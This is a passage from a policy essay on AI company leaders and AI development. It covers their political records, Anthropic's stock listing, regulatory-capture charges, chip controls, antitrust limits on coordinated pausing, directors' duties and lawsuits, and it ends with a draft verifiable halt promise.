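| xAI | Musk signed the 2023 letter and backed pacing | Signed the accord | Musk supported SB 1047 and helped to elect Trump |
| Meta | Its chief AI scientist signed the July statement | Signed the accord | Funds its own political groups; opposed SB 1047 |
| Nvidia | Huang disagreed with Amodei's call to slow down | Signed the accord | Opposes chip controls |

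Of the AI companies' political records, Anthropic's most closely matches its public statements. It has supported laws that would bind it and spent money to help elect people who might pass them. But SB 53, one of the laws it supported, did not limit how fast anyone could train a model, and Anthropic has not yet had to decide whether to back a specific bill that would.

### Stock market listings

Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the most of any listing on record. In its leaked prospectus, which Basu describes, the company set out a path to a value above $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can legally weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. This gives Amodei some legal protection if he slows development, but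 shareholders who bought hoping for rapid growth can still sell.

So far investors have not punished caution. The shares had fallen below their $83 offer price in the week before the November essay. On the day Amodei announced the training delay and the release pause, they rose 15.9% to close at $106.45, Ortutay reported. One day's trading is weak evidence, because other news also moves prices and investors may have expected the delay to be short. A year without a new model would test investors much more.

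In September, Altman postponed OpenAI's stock market listing until the company could "make confident safety decisions". The delay meant OpenAI avoided scrutiny from public shareholders, but it still had to satisfy investors because it was reportedly seeking to raise at least $30 billion privately at the same time, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. By 7 December, International Business Times was reporting in a headline that OpenAI was telling its employees to embrace pressure from Wall Street ahead of a listing in 2027.

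## Whether company leaders should press for a global halt

The head of an AI company who fears a catastrophe can stop alone, promise to stop if others do, campaign publicly for a binding halt, or keep developing AI while lobbying for rules and advantages. Most have kept developing and lobbying. Anthropic has loosely promised to stop if its rivals verifiably do, and Amodei has endorsed a global pause, but no head of a leading company has yet campaigned for one.

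| Course | What it would change | What it would cost the company |
|---|---|---|
| Stop alone | Ends the company's own contribution to the danger; rivals continue | Customers, staff and its place at the frontier |
| Promise to stop if others do | Nothing until the others agree, but it removes one of their reasons for refusing | Little if they refuse; some legal risk |
| Campaign for a binding halt | Puts the company's evidence, money and reputation behind a law | Political goodwill, and growth if it succeeds |
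| Develop and lobby | May raise safety standards; the race goes on | Least in money; more in credibility |

The leading American companies are usually at most a few months apart, so if one of them stopped, the frontier would move almost as fast as before. A company should still stop alone if it expects to lose control of its next model, even if a rival is about to train one just as dangerous. Amodei accepts this in principle. He says Anthropic would stop if he no longer believed people could build AI safely, but he has not said what evidence would change his mind.

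A company can campaign for a global halt without first stopping its own work. A manufacturer can meet today's pollution limits while asking for stricter ones that would also bind its competitors. Anthropic could likewise keep training models while pressing for a law that would require every company, including Anthropic, to stop.

### Why a leader's campaign could matter

Company heads see new models months before the public does. They know how much of their research AI agents do, which incidents their companies have kept quiet, and what their safety staff say in private. Employees can also warn people, but they cannot release the company's evidence or commit it to stopping. ABC News reported that an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning in September, shortly before several company heads called for a slowdown.

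A call for a halt is also more believable from someone who would lose by it than from someone who would benefit. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a senator thinks a company head is equally likely to be privately alarmed or not. Alarmed heads would call for a halt 60% of the time, and the others only 10% of the time because it would hurt their companies. After hearing such a call, the senator should be 86% sure that the head is alarmed. If the proposal also helped the company, so that 50% of the unalarmed heads would make it too, the senator should be only 55% sure.

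A promise to halt if rivals do too is easy to make, because the company gives up little if they refuse. But a leader who was sure that China would refuse could make the promise without expecting to halt. To be convincing, the company has to give something up immediately, for example by opening a data centre to a trial inspection or backing a bill that would bind it.

Companies invite suspicion when they only issue warnings. After OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other companies warned of a "limited window" to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, the consumer group Public Citizen accused them of fighting safeguards at the same time. The accusation, made in *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter*, applies less to Anthropic than to some other signatories, because Anthropic has backed state safety laws.

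There is also an ethical argument. Company heads have a stronger duty to act than a bystander with the same fears, because they are helping to create the danger and profit from it, and the people they endanger have not consented. They often reply that someone else would build the technology anyway. That may be a good reason not to stop alone, but it doesn't excuse them from asking governments to stop everyone.

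Even a campaign that would probably fail could be very valuable. If a halt would cut the risk of extinction by five percentage points, and a campaign made a halt one percentage point more likely, the campaign would cut the risk by 0.05 points. In a world of about 8.2 billion people, that would save roughly four million lives on average. A leader would have to subtract the deaths expected from delaying medical advances, so the argument is much weaker for anyone who thinks the danger is small.

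### Influence from the front

Amodei's main reason for staying at the frontier is what he calls the "Race to the Top". Anthropic adopts a safety practice, publishes its methods, and attracts people who want to work for a careful company. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. He admits this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

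Within days of Anthropic's commitment, Altman promised to admit embedded evaluators, which is some evidence for the effect. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is leading two races, because its progress also pushes rivals towards superintelligence. He considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate", so copying them would not make up for the extra speed. He also points out that Amodei says a company can exert this influence from second place. Job candidates may praise a safety practice mainly because they want Anthropic to hire them, which would mislead the companies they turned down.

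Mowshowitz's criticism is strongest on speed. If Anthropic can influence others from second place, it doesn't need the most capable model, and it is harder to justify doubling its pace, as METR estimates it has. Amodei's case for leading, even if correct, is not an argument against campaigning for a halt. A leading company's influence is useful only if the company uses it, and a binding halt would protect people from careless companies that never copy Anthropic's practices.

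### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic on X of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups.

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), made a similar charge in September 2026, after Amodei asked for permission to coordinate with rivals. Speaking for himself and without naming Anthropic, Ferguson said companies that wanted both regulation and an exemption from competition law were seeking "barriers to entry" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). By October the Trump administration was calling the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin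 Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

Anthropic's proposals only partly fit the charge. The main duties in California's SB 53 fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which spares start-ups. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that companies that comply with AI rules should still be liable for harm they carelessly cause. A company seeking protection would normally want stricter state laws blocked and compliance to shield it from liability. The charge is more plausible for chip controls, which hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

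A halt could protect the leading companies from competition. Under MIRI's draft, they could keep selling their existing models while the cap stopped newcomers from training anything as good. Their shareholders would still lose the growth they had paid for, but the companies might face no new competition for years. A leader who wanted to answer the charge of seeking a halt to shut out competitors could ask governments to regulate the prices of existing models during the halt, or to make their owners license them to competitors. Either measure would reduce the advantage that the leading companies gained from a halt.

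### Who should set the pace

Dave Karpf, who studies politics and the internet, thinks company heads should not set the pace of frontier AI development. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepts that Amodei is probably sincere but argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, and that Amodei would revise them if they hindered the company. Karpf adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public.

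Karpf is particularly sceptical of embedded evaluators, who lack the legal backing of bank supervisors. He expects them either to depend on the industry for high salaries or to earn far less than the company employees they work beside and eventually apply for jobs at the company. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's misleading accounts. METR avoided part of this problem by taking no payment for its October assessment.

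The objection counts heavily against a private agreement in which a few executives decide how fast the world gets AI, but much less against a campaign for a binding halt, because legislators and governments would then decide. Company leaders would still have too much influence if they wrote the law. They could reduce their influence by publishing their evidence, answering questions under oath and leaving the drafting to others.

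### If a halt is wrong or impossible

Leaders who think a halt would do more harm than good have no duty to campaign for one. Huang, for instance, disagreed even with Amodei's call to slow down. But leaders who hold this view should be willing to say how large the danger would have to be to make a halt worthwhile. Amodei can no longer use this view as a reason not to campaign, because he has said that a verifiable global pause that included China would be worth doing.

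The chances may be very low, as he estimates, but they depend partly on what people like him do. Verification is one of the main obstacles, and work on it has received little funding. Anthropic's listing raised about 20,000 times as much as the 2024 grants that Baker and colleagues found for one leading group of verification devices. Company heads could pay for prototypes and offer their data centres for testing without waiting for Beijing.

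A campaign could also backfire if Congress responded by halting only American companies, which Amodei opposes. A bill could prevent this by taking effect only after the President certified that Chinese developers were stopping too.

### Restraint at home and chip controls on China

Amodei asks for cooperation with China and for measures to hold it back. He supports three bills to tighten chip controls: the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security acts.

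He argues that developers with a secure lead can slow down without being overtaken. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and slows to half speed for a year while China continues at full speed. American developers make six months' progress and Chinese developers make twelve, so the lead shrinks to one month. If chip controls slow China by a quarter, the lead is still four months. On these figures, American companies could slow down for a year without China's consent and still be ahead.

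The opposing argument is that Beijing will not negotiate limits with people who are trying to make it lose. China's Commerce Ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang said Amodei admits that he needs China's cooperation while openly trying to widen America's lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. The complaint appeared in a state newspaper, but it is reasonable because the controls would hurt China whether or not it agreed to slow down.

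The two policies are consistent if the aim is for democracies to slow down while staying ahead, but they work poorly together if the aim is a global halt. If both countries verifiably stopped, the United States would no longer need to slow China, and the controls would be more useful as a concession to offer China. China might then join partly to have them lifted. But if it expects the controls to stay whatever it does, it has more reason to build its own chip factories, which inspectors would find harder to monitor.

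Amodei could resolve much of the conflict by saying publicly which controls he would give up in return for a verified halt. Washington could not easily recover chips once China had them, so it could limit sales to chips that went straight into registered, inspected data centres. Giving up those controls would leave Anthropic less protected from competitors, so the offer would also be good evidence that the controls were about safety.

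### Agreements between rivals

American competition law limits how companies may arrange a halt among themselves. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some of these, including agreements to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal whatever the motive. An agreement to stop developing products looks a lot like a restriction on output. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms.

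In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme called coordinated pausing. If a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause work on that model and similar ones and withhold related research. Other developers would learn of the failure and do the same. They would all investigate, add safeguards, and resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, assesses the legal risk of the four versions Alaga and Schuett considered.

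| Version | How it works | Risk under competition law |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | Developers sign a contract to pause if any of their models fails | Considerable; a court could treat it as an illegal restriction on output |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer signs separately with one auditor and pauses when the auditor reports a failure | Still a risk, though an independent auditor and objective tests would help the defence |
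| Legal requirement | A law or regulation orders the pause | None |

Congress could reduce the antitrust risk without granting a broad exemption. A 1993 law already requires courts to judge many joint research projects under the rule of reason, and lets those projects limit damages to the actual loss instead of triple that amount. The law does not cover restrictions on output, so Felstead suggests adding an exception for safety pauses that are transparent, temporary and open to review. The Justice Department can also tell companies in a business review letter whether it expects to challenge a plan, though private plaintiffs could still sue.

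On 18 September 2026, four consumers filed *Buist v. Anthropic*, a class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, by then part of SpaceX, of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. They claim that this harmed paying subscribers, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026) explains that they rely on public statements and have no leaked documents. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other leaders' support as acceptance. They also cite his remark that some conversations would need a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk.

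The lawsuit looks weak because none of the leaders' public statements set a speed or a limit on training. The plaintiffs' best evidence may be the confirmation by OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Whatever the court decides, the suit shows that conditional promises carry legal risk, because "We will stop if you stop" sounds much like an offer to a competitor.

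Few competition experts want a special exemption from antitrust law. When the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of them in November, most preferred guidance from the authorities. One panellist cited a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would make their work unsafe, and worried that if safety could excuse a restriction on competition, companies would soon offer other excuses (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *AI & Antitrust*, 2026). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption a ruse. The lawyer Evan Miller thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

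Antitrust law may well allow AI companies to conduct joint testing and share incident reports. It probably would not allow a joint halt unless a government ordered it. Companies are much freer to ask for such an order. Since 1961 the US Supreme Court has held that competitors may lobby together for a law even if it would restrict competition. But they may not stop work together to pressure the government. In 1990 the court ruled against lawyers who had jointly refused cases until Washington, D.C., raised their fees. A public campaign for a binding halt is therefore legally safer than a private agreement to begin one.

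### What directors owe shareholders

Directors of an ordinary American company must act in the interests of the company and its shareholders, but courts give them wide discretion. Under Delaware law, which governs many large companies, judges rarely overturn a decision that informed directors made in good faith without a personal conflict of interest. A board could decide that a halt would prevent ruinous accidents or lawsuits and so protect the company's long-term value. Its legal position would be weaker if it declared that shareholders' returns did not matter. In 2010 a Delaware court ruled against directors of the advertising site Craigslist who had relied partly on that argument to defend a measure against a shareholder.

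Directors of public benefit corporations, such as Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company, have more freedom because they must also weigh a public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good. A temporary global halt would easily fit that purpose, but a permanent end to development would fit less well because the purpose includes developing AI.

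Public benefit status allows directors to show restraint but does little to compel them. Members of the public cannot sue directors for neglecting the public benefit, but shareholders can if together they hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million. Shareholders can also vote against directors. Meta has no public benefit status, but Zuckerberg controls most of its votes, so he could survive a shareholder revolt that might remove another chief executive.

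Duties to shareholders are a poor excuse for company leaders who refuse to campaign for a halt. A conditional promise to halt should be even easier to defend, because the company would stop only when its main competitors did. A listed company would have to tell investors about a serious promise, and could not safely call it firm in public while treating it as optional internally.

### The lawsuit that cites leaders' warnings

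The consumers in *Buist* accuse companies of slowing down illegally. Four nonprofits, by contrast, want a judge to stop companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a California state court on 12 November 2026.

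The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful and unfair business practices, not only those that harm competitors. The practices they call unlawful include recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence. No court had ruled and no defendant had responded by 13 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

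Much of their argument relies on the companies' own statements. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", and Amodei's 2025 estimate of a roughly 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's share-offer filing of 10 November, which warned that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover.

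These statements help to show that the companies knew of the danger, but the plaintiffs must also show that developing the models breaks the law or is unfair. Private plaintiffs under this law must also have lost money or property. In 2023 California's Supreme Court let organisations count staff time and money spent responding to the practice they were challenging, which may help the nonprofits. A judge might still hesitate to shut down an industry that Congress has chosen not to restrict. Even a complete victory would stop only the companies named, and Chinese developers would carry on.

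The suit could make executives more cautious about what they say. Company lawyers may reasonably advise a chief executive not to give a probability of disaster that plaintiffs could quote later, and the public would lose useful information. But a listed company cannot stop discussing serious risks altogether, because it must disclose them to investors. A leader who had warned of catastrophe and campaigned for a binding halt would have a stronger defence in court than one who had given the same warning and lobbied against limits.

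### A promise that outsiders could test

Company leaders have made conditional promises before. OpenAI's charter commits it to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first. Felstead points out that the charter does not define such a project or say how close it must be. The charter says only that a typical trigger "might be" a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Nobody outside OpenAI could therefore show that it had broken this promise.

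| Term | Draft promise | How outsiders could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Who must join | We will stop on the date that the US and Chinese governments jointly set for every developer on a published list. The list includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. | Compare the governments' announcement with the list |
| What stops | We will start no training run above 10^24 FLOP and add no more than 10^23 FLOP in total to any existing model. No staff or AI agents will work on making general-purpose models more capable. We may continue safety research and keep serving existing models. | Inspectors publish a monthly finding for each limit |
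| How inspectors check | Inspectors whom both governments approve may stay at all our sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents. Embedded evaluators may question our researchers and publish their conclusions without our consent. | Inspectors and evaluators report any refusal of access |
| When it lapses | The promise ends after 180 days, or earlier if a binding law replaces it. It also ends if inspectors confirm that another listed developer has broken the halt and its government does not stop the violation within 30 days. | Check the dates and the inspectors' reports |
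| What we do now | Within 90 days we will give our government a list of our chips and host a trial inspection. We will publish our political spending on AI and support a bill to make the halt binding. | Check whether the inspection happened, and read the bill and the spending records |

The promise would cover the period between a joint announcement by the two governments and a binding law, which could take Congress months or years to pass. Each company would first ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, then make its promise to its own government without negotiating the terms with rivals. These steps would reduce but not remove the risk under competition law, so the government should replace the promise with a legal order as soon as it could.

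The limit on research would be the hardest to check, and a state could still hide a project, but cheating would do less damage because the halt would last only 180 days. In Gan's model, a follower that starts six months behind needs about 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. An American leader with a six-month advantage would probably still be ahead when the halt ended, even if a Chinese developer cheated from the first day.

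Inspectors, not the company, would decide whether a rival had cheated, because a company that made that judgment itself would always have an excuse to resume development. The commitments for the first 90 days do not depend on what China or any competitor does. If a company refused the trial inspection or paid to defeat the bill, the public would have good reason to doubt the rest of its promise.
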